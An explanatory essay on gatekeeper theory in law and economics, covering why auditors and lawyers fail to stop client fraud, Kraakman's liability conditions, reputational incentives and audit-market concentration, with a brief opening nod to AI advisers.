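# Gatekeeper theory: why auditors and lawyers fail as reputational intermediaries, and what carries over to AI advisers

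## What a gatekeeper is, and why auditors and lawyers are called gatekeepers

In corporate and securities law, a gatekeeper is an outside party who can prevent a client's misconduct by withholding cooperation or approval. The usual example is an auditor, because a listed company cannot properly publish its annual accounts without the auditor's signature. A more disputed example is a lawyer whose letter is required before a deal can close. The theory comes mostly from American law professors, above all Reinier Kraakman, who studied when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for a client's wrongdoing, and John Coffee, who tried to explain why they so often fail to stop it. It drew wide attention after the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts, collapsed in 2001. Much of the theory concerns the incentives of someone who vouches for the client that pays them, and a similar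 problem may arise when AI systems advise people and firms or vet what they do.

### The company, its managers, its auditor and its investors

In October 2018 General Electric disclosed that the US Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation into its accounting. The company had just announced a quarterly loss of $22.8 billion after an accounting change. Coffee (2019) points out in *Why Do Auditors Fail?* that KPMG, one of the Big Four firms that audit most large companies, had audited GE for more than 109 years. An investigation doesn't prove that the accounts were wrong, and GE's shareholders could not check for themselves. They could read the annual report, but they could not visit the plants, go through the contracts or test the estimates behind the profit figure. Their main outside assurance that the numbers were right was a report signed by KPMG.

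GE was the client company, and KPMG was the gatekeeper. GE's managers ran the business and drew up the accounts. Like most American executives, who are paid largely in shares and options, they had reason to want accounts that looked good. Investors relied on what KPMG signed. The company is formally the client, but the auditor deals day to day with the managers, whose interests can differ from those of the shareholders.

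According to Coffee, managers hire the auditor, although in large American companies a committee of the board now makes the formal appointment. The company pays the fee, so the money ultimately comes from shareholders. Investors rely on the audit, but they have no contract with the auditor and little say in who it is. Coffee calls this "a basic disconnect", because auditors serve investors but managers hire them.

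A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an adviser, human or AI, acts. A lawyer's principal is clearly the client, but an auditor's is less clear. The company signs the engagement letter, yet Coffee describes auditors as agents of the investors, which would make the investors the principal even though they neither choose the auditor nor negotiate with it. Economists call the losses that follow when an agent's interests diverge from the principal's "agency costs", and Coffee thinks these costs are inherently high in auditing.

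### What the auditor signs and what the lawyer signs

An audit opinion is a short signed report in which an accounting firm states whether, in its judgement, a company's accounts fairly present its finances under the applicable accounting rules. The firm tests samples of transactions and examines the managers' estimates, and offers reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee. If it finds a problem, it can qualify the opinion, state that the accounts are misleading, or decline to give an opinion. American securities law requires a company with publicly traded shares to obtain an accountant's sign-off before it releases its annual report (*The New Gatekeepers*, *Virginia Law Review*). A company that cannot get one is in trouble with the regulator, may lose its stock exchange listing, and will struggle to raise new money.

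Gatekeeper theorists worry most about acquiescence, in which a gatekeeper goes along with conduct that it should have refused to approve. But an auditor can also sign false accounts because it was deceived or careless. In the 2001 article *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy, a San Diego law professor, cites the indictment of managers at Aurora Foods, who allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Partnoy thinks any gatekeeper would have found that fraud very costly to uncover. In 2018, a trial court awarded $625.3 million against PricewaterhouseCoopers for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank, an Alabama bank that failed after the 2008 crisis. The award went to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, so shareholders aren't always the ones who lose when an audit fails.

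A lawyer's closing opinion is a letter delivered when a transaction completes. In a typical loan, the borrower's lawyer addresses it to the lender and states as legal conclusions that the borrower exists as a company, has the power to borrow, and is bound by the contract. The lender usually won't pay out without the letter, so a lawyer who refuses to sign can hold up the loan. The letter normally gives no assurance that the borrower is solvent or that its figures are honest. Partnoy complains that law firms spend untold hours investigating securities issues and then give "extraordinarily narrow representations" in their opinions.

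Lawyers also act as gatekeepers when privately acquired shares are resold. American law restricts the resale of shares that a buyer acquired privately from the company, but Rule 144 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sets out conditions under which the holder may sell them to the public. In practice, a lawyer's letter stating that these conditions are met lets the shares into the market. When the SEC brought a case against a lawyer over such letters, the head of its New York office said that the lawyer had "flouted his responsibilities as a gatekeeper" and churned the letters out for quick money. A commentator with no part in the case quotes the remark and objects to it in a blog post on corporate law, *How Much Would You Charge For A Rule 144 Opinion?* (2013).

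Besides writing letters, corporate lawyers gain leverage by overseeing due diligence, the investigation of a company before a deal, and by drafting the documents in which the company describes itself to buyers of its securities. Henning (2017), in *The New Corporate Gatekeeper*, summarises Coffee's view that this work puts them in a position to stop a transaction if they find something wrong. Litigators have no comparable opportunity because they usually become involved after the wrongdoing has happened.

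### The wide sense and the narrow sense

Scholars use the word "gatekeeper" in two ways, and a fair amount of the argument about lawyers comes from mixing them up.

Kraakman (1986) uses "gatekeeper" in the wide sense. In *Gatekeepers*, he asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who might be able to prevent it. He defined "gatekeeper liability" as the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Under this definition, a gatekeeper needs no profession or famous name, only the ability to refuse something the wrongdoer needs. Partnoy describes the "gate" as whatever certification the wrongdoer must have for the scheme to go ahead, though "certification" is too narrow a word for some of Kraakman's cases.

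Employers are the clearest of those cases. Kraakman mentions proposals to punish employers who hire immigrants without the right to work. An employer who turns such an applicant away blocks a breach of immigration law by withholding a job, without vouching for anyone. However, *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, an article on immigration enforcement, refers to the "chronic failure" of efforts to enlist employers in this way.

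*The New Gatekeepers* describes companies that are even further removed from the professions. American regulators have required Facebook to monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers, Citibank to audit call centres for deceptive selling, and Exxon to review environmental standards on offshore oil platforms. Each can stop dealing with an offender, which can be devastating to the offender, so each has the power that Kraakman had in mind. But Exxon is usually the platform operator's customer, or at least a partner the operator can't do without, whereas KPMG sells its services to the company it checks. An earlier order required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices, but if the auditor refused, Facebook could take its business elsewhere. The article argues that a private enforcer is stronger when it is the offender's customer and weaker when the offender is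 its customer. This seems right as far as it goes, and it attributes the auditor's weakness to who pays whom rather than to anything peculiar to accountants.

Coffee uses the term more narrowly. He grants that "gatekeeper" can mean anyone with a veto, but he focuses on repeat players who certify or verify something for investors, and so vouch for a company that has more reason to deceive than they do. Coffee and others also call them reputational intermediaries, meaning gatekeepers that vouch for a client to third parties and stake their reputational capital on the assurance. Reputational capital is the future income they expect because others trust their word. *Understanding Enron*, Coffee's article on the company's collapse, describes such firms as pledging this capital to back information that investors cannot easily verify.

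Partnoy uses a numerical example to show why a company would pay a gatekeeper. Suppose a company offers securities worth fifty dollars, but buyers don't believe it. They will offer less, and the honest company loses the difference. It could build its own reputation for honesty, but that takes time and money that a young company may not have. If a third party whom buyers already trust confirms the value at little cost, buyers will pay the fifty dollars. The example also shows the temptation to cheat, since a company with securities worth twenty-five dollars would want the same confirmation even more.

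Auditors are gatekeepers in both senses. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, also fit both, though less neatly. Their grades can act as a veto because many institutions will not, or are not allowed to, buy a bond without a good enough grade. Securities analysts, who publish forecasts and recommendations about companies' shares, are on Coffee's list of reputational intermediaries but have no real veto, because a company can sell shares without an analyst's signature. The employer, by contrast, has a veto but does not vouch.

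Lawyers are harder to classify, and Coffee's treatment of them has changed. The Enron article names attorneys alongside auditors and analysts as people who pledge their reputational capital. A year later, Coffee (2003), in *The Attorney as Gatekeeper*, used a definition much closer to a veto, describing independent professionals whose refusal of "consent, approval, or rating" may prevent a corporation from carrying out a transaction or keeping a status it wants. Then Coffee (2004), in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform*, defined a gatekeeper as "a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors" and left attorneys out of his plan to make gatekeepers liable without proof of fault. Replying to that plan, Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, remarks that the definition is narrower than the one many other scholars use. These accounts don't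 exactly contradict each other. A deal lawyer has a veto whenever the deal needs the lawyer's opinion letter, but the lawyer's reputation adds less for outsiders than an auditor's does.

The terms "gatekeeper" and "reputational intermediary" both trace back to work published in 1984. *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (Gilson and Kraakman 1984), an article on how information gets into share prices, argued that an investment banker, who brings a company's new securities to market, is useful "whenever verification is costly". The idea of the reputational intermediary grew out of that argument. In the same year Kraakman, writing alone in the *Yale Law Journal*, discussed "gatekeeper liability" and said that the law could recruit gatekeepers from the outside directors, lawyers, accountants and investment bankers who serve a company's managers. Later writers merged the two ideas so thoroughly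 that Ronald Gilson himself, at a symposium in 2001, suggested that the terms might mean entirely different things. It is safest to use "gatekeeper" in Kraakman's wide sense and "reputational intermediary" only for gatekeepers who also vouch for a company.

### Refusing and reporting

A gatekeeper can act against wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. If the auditor does not sign or the lawyer does not issue the letter, the transaction stalls, whether or not anyone else learns why. Kraakman contrasted gatekeepers with whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to someone outside, such as a regulator or a newspaper, often after the harm has begun. One person can be both. A gatekeeper's refusal achieves little if the client can find somebody else to sign, while whistleblowing depends on someone acting on the report.

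The distinction between refusing and reporting matters a lot for lawyers, because they owe their clients confidentiality. Henning thinks a modest gatekeeping role is fairly compatible with loyalty to the client, since making sure that a transaction is lawful is already part of a deal lawyer's job, and a company is usually better off for not having broken the law. He is troubled by the drift from refusing towards reporting. He sees regulators and prosecutors coming to expect company lawyers to bring them evidence of violations, with a possible charge of obstructing justice for those who don't. Yet the SEC's whistleblower programme generally doesn't pay a company's lawyers for what they learned while representing it. He thinks the position of in-house lawyers is close to untenable, since they have a single client, see its managers every day, and may lack the independence expected of a gatekeeper,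 who is supposed to be an outsider.

Others reject the label even when it means only refusing to cooperate. The Rule 144 post argues that a gatekeeper has responsibilities beyond the client, and that the SEC's language quietly moves a lawyer's duty from the client to society. Thomas Morgan, a law professor whom Henning quotes, calls the term "almost useless" and advises a lawyer with a dishonest client to get out at once. But a lawyer who gets out is withholding cooperation, and if the client cannot close the deal without a lawyer, this blocks the deal, as Kraakman's gatekeeper is supposed to do. The objection is stronger against Coffee's sense of the word, in which the lawyer would owe something to investors who never hired the lawyer.

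The power to refuse also makes a gatekeeper's approval valuable, and a client can misuse that approval. Managers responsible for a false or incomplete disclosure, for example, can answer that their lawyer approved it. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued in 2022 that contrived legal advice can shield such people from liability, and that this "turns the role of gatekeeper on its head", as reported by Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog.

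## Kraakman's conditions for holding gatekeepers liable

The law can already punish a company that publishes false accounts and the managers who falsified them, so punishing the auditor too needs further justification. Kraakman's case for gatekeeper liability, in his articles of 1984 and 1986, starts from the limits of these direct penalties and then depends on whether a gatekeeper can do better at an acceptable cost.

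### Where direct penalties run out

A penalty deters someone who weighs gains against risks only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain. If a fraud would bring a company $10 million and regulators catch one such fraud in four, the fine must exceed $40 million. A company that owns only $15 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $3.75 million however large the fine. If regulators caught only one fraud in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion, which few companies could pay.

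Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reviewed the economic and legal literature on wrongdoers who cannot pay. When an employee cannot pay for the harm they cause, the usual remedy is to make the employer pay, since the employer has more money and can supervise. This works badly when the wrongdoers run the company. Managers who expect bankruptcy may lie to investors to protect their jobs, and a fine on a company that is about to fail won't deter them. Damages also come out of the company's assets, so one group of innocent investors compensates another. Courts can hold the managers personally liable, but solvent companies normally protect their managers from ordinary claims through insurance or a promise to reimburse them. Kraakman's 1984 work described liability for outside directors and accountants as a way to supplement company penalties that may be too weak.

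Detection is the larger difficulty when wrongdoers are numerous and hard to identify. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies Kraakman's framework to the internet and gives the example of the No Electronic Theft Act, which let American prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works online without seeking a profit. Congress did not give enforcement enough money or priority, and copying did not fall back to its pre-internet level.

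A gatekeeper can act before the harm happens. If an auditor refuses to sign false accounts, no investor relies on them, and nobody has to find the culprits or collect from them afterwards. Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, called this an elegant strategy when it works, because "wrongdoing is prevented, rather than punished after the fact". Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, thinks the strategy is justified only where it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than direct liability would, and that this is hard to establish.

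### The four conditions

Kraakman's 1986 article gave four conditions for imposing gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to keep the gate without the threat of liability.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
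4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Auditors of listed companies and employers who check work permits have trouble meeting different ones of Kraakman's conditions. Kraakman mentioned proposed penalties for employers, which Congress enacted later in 1986.

**Serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.** This condition excludes minor wrongs, for which, as Zittrain observes, lawmakers can sometimes change the rule to fit what people do, as a college might pave the paths people already take across the grass. Accounting fraud is clearly serious, and a fine may not deter it, as the failing company above shows. The condition also considers only practicable penalties. A life sentence for every false invoice might deter fraud, but no legislature is likely to pass it and few juries would convict. In the employer's case, fines probably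 won't deter a migrant who can earn several times the wage available at home and owns little that a court could seize. Whether working without a permit is serious enough to justify enlisting every employer is a political question that the test doesn't settle.

**Inadequate private incentives.** Liability adds little but cost if an auditor would already refuse to sign false accounts for fear of losing its reputation. Victor Goldberg, whom Partnoy cites, argued in 1988 that reputation already gave auditors sufficient reason to detect fraud. Partnoy finds it odd that many scholars doubt that reputation keeps companies honest but assume that it works for the companies' gatekeepers, and he wants a strong reason for treating the two differently. One partial answer is that an auditor has many clients and gains less from any single fraud, but this shows only that its incentive is better than the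 company's, and it may still be too weak. Eckstein and Shapira, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, find that the outside advisers who help companies follow the law are rarely accountable when compliance fails.

The employer meets this condition much more clearly. A worker without a permit may do the job as well as anyone, perhaps for lower pay, and customers seldom ask about permits. Without a legal penalty, the employer has hardly any reason to turn the applicant away.

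**Reliable prevention.** The employer does much worse on this condition, because an applicant can try one employer after another and needs only one to accept. If nine in ten employers obey the law and an applicant tries twenty at random, the chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the applicant finds work about seven times in eight. If a large company can choose among only four audit firms, and each would refuse nine times in ten, the company has about a 34 per cent chance of finding one that will sign. These figures are invented and assume that each gatekeeper decides independently, but they show why the number of alternatives can matter as much as the honesty of any one gatekeeper.

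Being able to prevent misconduct and being willing to do so are separate requirements. Gilson distinguished them in his analysis of strategic litigation, which is brought to impose costs on a rival rather than to enforce a legal right. Lawyers could stop such suits by refusing to file them, but only if they could recognise the suits in advance, wanted to refuse, and had clients who would accept the refusal. Gilson thought the last requirement had failed. Lawyers could refuse when clients knew little about legal services and found it costly to change firms, because a new firm would have to learn their business. Better-informed clients can take the work elsewhere. Gilson admitted that this history was stylised and had no reliable data behind it, so it offers a possible explanation for weaker gatekeeping by lawyers but doesn't prove that their gatekeeping weakened.

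**Detection at reasonable cost.** An auditor already goes through the client's records, so looking harder for fraud should cost less than sending in a new investigator. But some fraud is very costly to find, like the second set of books at Aurora Foods. Partnoy thinks that in such cases society gains almost nothing from the money spent on detection or from the later lawsuit over whether the auditor should have noticed.

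The threat of liability can also discourage gatekeepers from looking for wrongdoing. Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, reports that the auditing profession long resisted any undertaking to detect fraud, and he blames the emphasis on punishment. An auditor that shows it can find fraud invites a lawsuit whenever it misses a case. Kraakman reports a similar result for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring helps such a company prevent crimes but can also produce evidence that convicts it, so it may choose to monitor less. Cunningham would add rewards for gatekeepers that do the job well. Partnoy, like Coffee, has proposed liability without proof of fault. Tuch notes a related flaw, that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing.

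Legal rules have little effect if somebody else pays the penalty. Investment banks that sell a company's new securities can be liable for its fraud, but Partnoy notes that they rarely pay, partly because the company generally agrees to cover their losses. An employer can inspect job applicants' documents in minutes and at little cost, but the inspection catches very little if applicants can buy good forgeries. A rule that punished every mistake would require employers to become experts in foreign passports.

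### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman also distinguished the kinds of work the law can require of gatekeepers. A "bouncer" refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, as a bar's doorman turns away anyone without proof of age. A "chaperone" has a long, close relationship with the client, and watches and can influence what the client does. The employer checking permits is a bouncer. Auditors and business lawyers are closer to chaperones, since they come to know their clients' affairs and their work requires them to know the rules that apply.

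A bouncer's duty takes little work to perform and is fairly easy for a court to judge, but a forged document may satisfy the test. A chaperone can spot wrongdoing that no document would reveal, such as a change in how managers estimate bad debts. But the close relationship this requires makes the chaperone more expensive, and usually more dependent on the client, because the chaperone will not want to lose a relationship deep enough to provide real knowledge.

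Two American online defamation cases that Zittrain discusses show what can happen when a court picks the wrong regime. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that it was carrying defamatory material, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court treated the service Prodigy like a newspaper publisher, because Prodigy had advertised itself as family-oriented and removed objectionable messages. This made Prodigy responsible, as a chaperone, for everything its subscribers posted, although it was in no position to know whether a stranger's remark about an investment bank was true.

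The Prodigy court recognized that a service might respond to the ruling by screening less. Congress overrode the decision in 1996. Zittrain also describes a more modest duty, under which a service would remove a message after the injured person complained about it. This is closer to a bouncer's job, since the service would rely mostly on the complaint to find the message.

### How wrongdoers get past the gate

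Kraakman writes that, for intentional misconduct, much depends on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". The simplest way is to find a laxer gatekeeper. Companies sometimes ask several accounting firms how they would treat a doubtful transaction and hire the one with the most convenient answer, which is called opinion shopping. Gilson discusses making companies disclose it, so that the search itself damages the client. Liability can also prevent opinion shopping, but only if it applies to all gatekeepers and they have enough money to fear it. A tiny firm with no assets has as little to lose as the bankrupt company in the earlier example, so wrongdoers have good reason to seek it out.

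A wrongdoer can also corrupt the gatekeeper it has, even without a bribe. Partnoy mentions that a gatekeeper might expect higher fees and future business from an inaccurate certification, and an employer who wants cheap labour may need no inducement at all. Liability helps by making the gatekeeper's cooperation more expensive. A gatekeeper that expects to pay $2 million if it signs will want at least that much in return, and some frauds won't be worth the expense.

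The remaining route is to do without a gatekeeper. A worker can take cash jobs or trade as self-employed, and a company can stay off the stock exchange and borrow from lenders who don't insist on an audit. Zittrain's example is file-sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but newer software often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. He concludes that the ruling had no practical effect on the use of file-sharing software. Holding intermediaries liable can, over time, favour methods that don't need them.

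Fraud may be harder to commit in large transactions, because several gatekeepers work on each one. According to *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, earlier scholars overlooked this and asked what rule would suit a gatekeeper acting alone. A fraudulent company may have to get past its auditor, two law firms and an investment bank, which is much harder if each checks independently than if each assumes the others have checked.

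### Hamdani's objection: who pays for the liability

Kraakman counted harm to innocent third parties among the reasons for caution. Hamdani (2003) developed this objection in *Gatekeeper Liability*, arguing that gatekeepers that face greater liability will charge more. If clients differ in their intentions, the higher price may drive away honest clients without deterring wrongdoers.

A hypothetical audit firm has 100 clients, and each audit costs $500,000 to perform. Ten clients are committing fraud, and the firm can't tell which. Under a new rule it must pay $2 million for each fraud it fails to stop, or $20 million in all, so it raises every client's fee by $200,000 to $700,000. Thirty honest companies leave because an audit is worth only $650,000 to them. The other sixty honest companies gain far more from an audit and stay, as do the ten fraudulent companies, which each expect to make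 $1 million. The firm now has 70 clients, including all ten fraudulent ones, and must raise its fee to about $786,000 to cover its audit costs and the same $20 million.

Hamdani does not conclude that gatekeepers should escape liability, because liability also gives them a reason to monitor their clients. Suppose the firm spends another $100,000 checking each client and exposes nine of the ten frauds. It refuses those nine clients and spreads the costs over the remaining 91. The fee comes to about $630,000 and the thirty honest companies stay, so the rule works as its supporters intended.

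The objection is therefore strongest where gatekeepers can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones, where closer checking would not help much, and where honest clients gain less from the gatekeeper's approval than dishonest ones do. In the first two circumstances, Kraakman's requirement of detection at reasonable cost is close to failing. The objection also requires that honest clients can leave. A listed company cannot drop its audit, so a higher price would take effect more slowly, by discouraging smaller companies from listing. Audit firms may also respond to liability by choosing their clients differently, which Alzola (2017), in *Beware of the Watchdog*, includes among the objections to gatekeeper liability. A young company with an unusual business could then struggle to find an auditor even though its accounts are honest.

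A similar problem can arise with employers, although they don't charge applicants a fee. An employer who fears a fine and can't tell whether foreign documents are genuine may avoid applicants who look or sound foreign. Lawful immigrants and some citizens then lose jobs, while an applicant with a convincing forgery and a native accent gets hired.

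## How reputation is supposed to keep an auditor honest

Auditors are usually expected to refuse false accounts, even without the threat of liability, because their income depends on their reputation. A large audit firm has hundreds or thousands of clients, each providing a small share of its income. They pay partly because investors and lenders believe what the firm signs. If the firm knowingly approves one client's false accounts and the public finds out, investors may doubt its signature on other clients' accounts too. Many honest clients would then move to another auditor whose signature investors still trusted, so the firm would have risked most of its business for one client's fee.

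Philip Laskawy, who had recently retired as global chairman of Ernst & Young, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation mattered too much.

American judges have reasoned the same way. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, two investors sued the auditor of Continental Illinois, a bank that needed some $2 billion of public money to survive in the 1980s. They claimed that the firm had certified the accounts knowing that borrowers would not repay many of the bank's loans. Judge Frank Easterbrook (1990) described a reputation for honesty as an accountant's greatest asset and thought it would be irrational for an auditor to join in a client's fraud. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, but the case never reached evidence about what the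 auditor knew, because the complaint alleged billions of dollars in understated bad loans without one example of a loan that the auditor should have caught. In a later case over the company Cygne, Judge Kram also found it economically irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation and licence, and possibly huge damages, to preserve its fee (Journal of Accountancy, 1998).

Using the theory in court is somewhat circular. Fear of exposure deters an auditor only if misconduct is likely to come out, and lawsuits are one way it does. If judges presume that auditors have no motive to cheat, fewer suits will get far enough for investors to see the auditor's working papers.

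### How likely exposure has to be

Suppose a client will leave unless its auditor signs false accounts. Let G be the value to the firm of keeping this client, L the value of the other business it would lose on exposure, and p the chance of exposure. If the firm refuses, it loses the client and keeps everything else, so count that outcome as zero. If it signs and nobody finds out, it gains G. If somebody does find out, it loses L, and it loses this client as well, so it never gets G. On average, signing is worth (1 − p)G − pL, which is more than zero when

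p < G / (G + L)

Acquiescence pays when the chance of exposure is below this break-even point.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had revenue of $9.3 billion in 2001 and, on Coffee's figures, hoped to earn $100 million a year from Enron. If exposure would destroy the firm, and the whole $9.3 billion is counted as business from other clients, the break-even chance of exposure is 100/(100 + 9,300), or about 1.1 per cent. Andersen should therefore have refused to sign unless it was almost sure it would not be caught. If exposure would cost only 5 per cent of the other business, the loss falls to $465 million a year and the break-even chance rises to 100/565, or about 18 per cent. A firm that saw a one-in-ten chance of exposure would refuse if exposure meant ruin, but sign if it meant losing 5 per cent of its other business. Andersen's collapse after Enron is the best-known test of how large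 the loss can be.

The calculation uses revenues, so it assumes that Enron's work was as profitable per dollar as the rest of Andersen's work. That may be wrong for large clients. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022), studying British audit firms, find that the Big Four's profitability rises with a client's size and complexity. If Enron's work had been twice as profitable per dollar as the rest, the 18 per cent would rise to about 30 per cent.

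The calculation also uses annual figures in place of long-run values, which assumes that the gains and losses run over the same years and that the firm discounts them equally. In practice the fees come first and exposure may come years later. If exposure takes five years and the firm discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, the break-even point rises from 18 per cent to about 28 per cent, because the firm keeps five years of fees and gives the eventual loss less weight. Damages and fines would add to L and lower the break-even point again.

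### Why a larger firm has more to lose

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), and in a companion paper that year, that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones because they have more to lose. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain that her argument starts with the cost of getting to know a client. Suppose the first audit costs $700,000, each later one costs $500,000, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years. The five audits cost $2.7 million, or $540,000 a year, and competition should push the annual fee down to about that level. The firm then loses $160,000 in the first year and earns it back at $40,000 a year over the next four. Accountants call this first-year discount low-balling. DeAngelo called the later surplus a "client-specific quasi-rent",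 meaning income above the cost of continuing to serve that client, which the auditor loses if the client leaves early.

This surplus gives the client some power over its auditor, who loses the money if the client leaves. But the auditor also expects a surplus from each of its other clients, and DeAngelo treats the total as a "collateral bond", in effect a deposit that the firm forfeits if it is caught cheating. In the example, a firm loses $160,000 if the difficult client leaves. If it is caught cheating, a firm with ten other clients at the same stage has $1.6 million at stake, and a firm with a thousand has $160 million.

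If the firm has n other clients of equal value and exposure drives away a fraction d of them, the break-even point is 1/(1 + dn). If everyone leaves, that is about 9 per cent for the firm with ten other clients and 0.1 per cent for the firm with a thousand. But size doesn't help if d shrinks in proportion to the firm's growth. A firm that would lose all of its ten other clients has the same reason to refuse as one that would lose ten out of a thousand.

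Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown empirically that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and that DeAngelo had paid little attention to what clients want from an audit. They also criticised the argument's treatment of audit quality, which DeAngelo defined as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. A large collateral bond gives an auditor a clear reason to report a breach, but they found its connection with discovering one "very vague". A firm with a lot at stake may train its staff better, but DeAngelo's argument about losing clients doesn't establish that.

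Auditors may have a reason to stay honest even if repeat audits don't cost less, because any profit from other clients gives the firm something to lose. In *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003), that profit comes from reputation. All auditors in the model are equally capable, but lenders trust only some of them. A client whose business turns out to be in bad shape can offer its auditor a bribe, which in practice might be consulting work. If the client later fails, an investigation shows whether the auditor lied, and an auditor that lied must leave the industry.

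A trusted auditor will accept a bribe only if it is at least as large as the chance of being caught multiplied by the value of the auditor's future fees. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year and values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Its future fees are worth $9 million today. If the client has a 60 per cent chance of failing, and failure would expose the auditor, the smallest acceptable bribe is $5.4 million, which a struggling client may be unable or unwilling to pay. Trusted auditors can also charge more than others, so they have more to lose.

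McLennan and Park find that this works only while newcomers can't easily join the trusted group. If the group grows large enough, the extra fee its members can charge shrinks, and beyond a certain size they no longer have enough reason to refuse bribes. DeAngelo's argument favours large firms, but in this model those firms' combined growth could weaken the incentive that makes them trustworthy.

### What else has to be true

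Even a firm with a lot to lose will be careful only if someone is likely to discover its lapses. In McLennan and Park's model, an investigation happens only when the client fails, so an auditor that covers up a company's bad year runs no risk if the company recovers. Suppose that 30 per cent of such companies fail and that investigators uncover the auditor's part in half of those cases. The chance of exposure is then 15 per cent, which is below the 18 per cent break-even point in the Andersen example.

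Investors also have to blame the auditor for the right failures, which is difficult when the accounts depend on estimates. As Easterbrook observed in the Continental Illinois case, someone can always say that a bank should have written off a bad loan sooner. Outsiders see the loss, but they usually can't tell whether the managers misjudged it, hid it from the auditor, or hid it with the auditor's help. A dishonest auditor keeps its clients if investors treat every failure as an honest mistake. But blaming the auditor for every failure also hurts honest auditors, so they gain less by refusing to approve misleading accounts.

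The threat of losing its reputation also does less to keep an auditor honest if investors can't tell good auditors from bad ones before a scandal. Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, argues that contracts alone often give certifiers enough reason to do careful work, but that this can fail when buyers don't know how good each certifier is. Choi proposes that lawmakers publish certifiers' past records so that the market can pay careless ones less.

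Early studies of whether the market distinguished among auditors gave mixed results, according to Simunic and Stein. Nichols and Smith looked at 51 listed companies that switched between one of the eight largest audit firms and a smaller one in the 1970s. Share prices tended to rise when a company moved to a larger firm and fall when it moved to a smaller one, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of 397 American audits found that the big firms charged no more than the others, while a study of 136 Australian companies found that they charged significantly more. This evidence is old and the samples are small, so it doesn't rule out a real difference in quality. Fees are also a poor guide to it, because a large firm may have lower costs and a higher bill may just reflect more work.

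The quality of individual audits is even harder to see. Coffee reports that members of an international forum of audit regulators found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2017. Many deficiencies have nothing to do with fraud, and inspectors often select riskier audits, so the figure doesn't mean that 40 per cent of published accounts are unreliable. But an investor who sees only a standard signed report is unlikely to know which audits were deficient.

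The theory also assumes that clients want a strict auditor, because investors will pay more for shares in a company whose auditor they trust. In McLennan and Park's model, companies that expect good results choose trusted auditors, and companies with poorer prospects choose auditors they can bribe. Coffee suspects that many managers would rather have a deferential and perfunctory audit. If so, an audit becomes a standard product, and audit firms compete by cutting its cost instead of improving it.

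There is some evidence against Coffee's suspicion. In a doctoral thesis, Mert, working with Angela Pettinicchio, measured audit quality by the American audit regulator's inspection findings and found that clients prefer auditors with better results. This suggests that quality attracts clients on average, but a manager who wants to hide something may still choose differently.

Finally, the firm has to act as a single decision-maker. The formula compares one client's fees with the whole firm's other income, but the partner in charge of that client may depend on it for a much larger share of their own income.

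### When there are only a few firms to choose from

Even if all of this holds, the size of the loss depends on where dissatisfied clients can go. There were eight large audit firms until two mergers in 1989 reduced them to six. A merger in 1998 left five, and Andersen's collapse left four. Coffee argues that in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, a firm may have less reason to protect its reputation, because it only needs to be seen as no worse than its rivals at finding fraud. He suggests that such a firm may treat its reputation as a "wasting asset", using it up gradually by accommodating managers while trying to avoid a scandal serious enough to threaten its standing. He offers this as one of several possible explanations and doesn't claim to have proved it.

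A client gains little by leaving a tarnished Big Four firm if the other three are just as tarnished, so L, the other business a firm loses on exposure, may be small. Coffee notes that none of the four escaped the scandals of 2018. If exposure would have cost Andersen only 1 per cent of its other business, covering for Enron would have been profitable at any probability of exposure below about 52 per cent.

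Some large clients have stayed with audit firms after serious trouble. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* mentions that KPMG paid a record fine over tax shelters in 2005, yet the US Treasury and Citigroup kept it as their auditor. The insurer AIG repeatedly rehired PwC, although AIG's shareholders had sued PwC and settled more than once. These are a few selected cases, and the clients may have stayed because changing auditors is expensive. KPMG's offence was in its tax work, which clients may have seen as separate from its audits.

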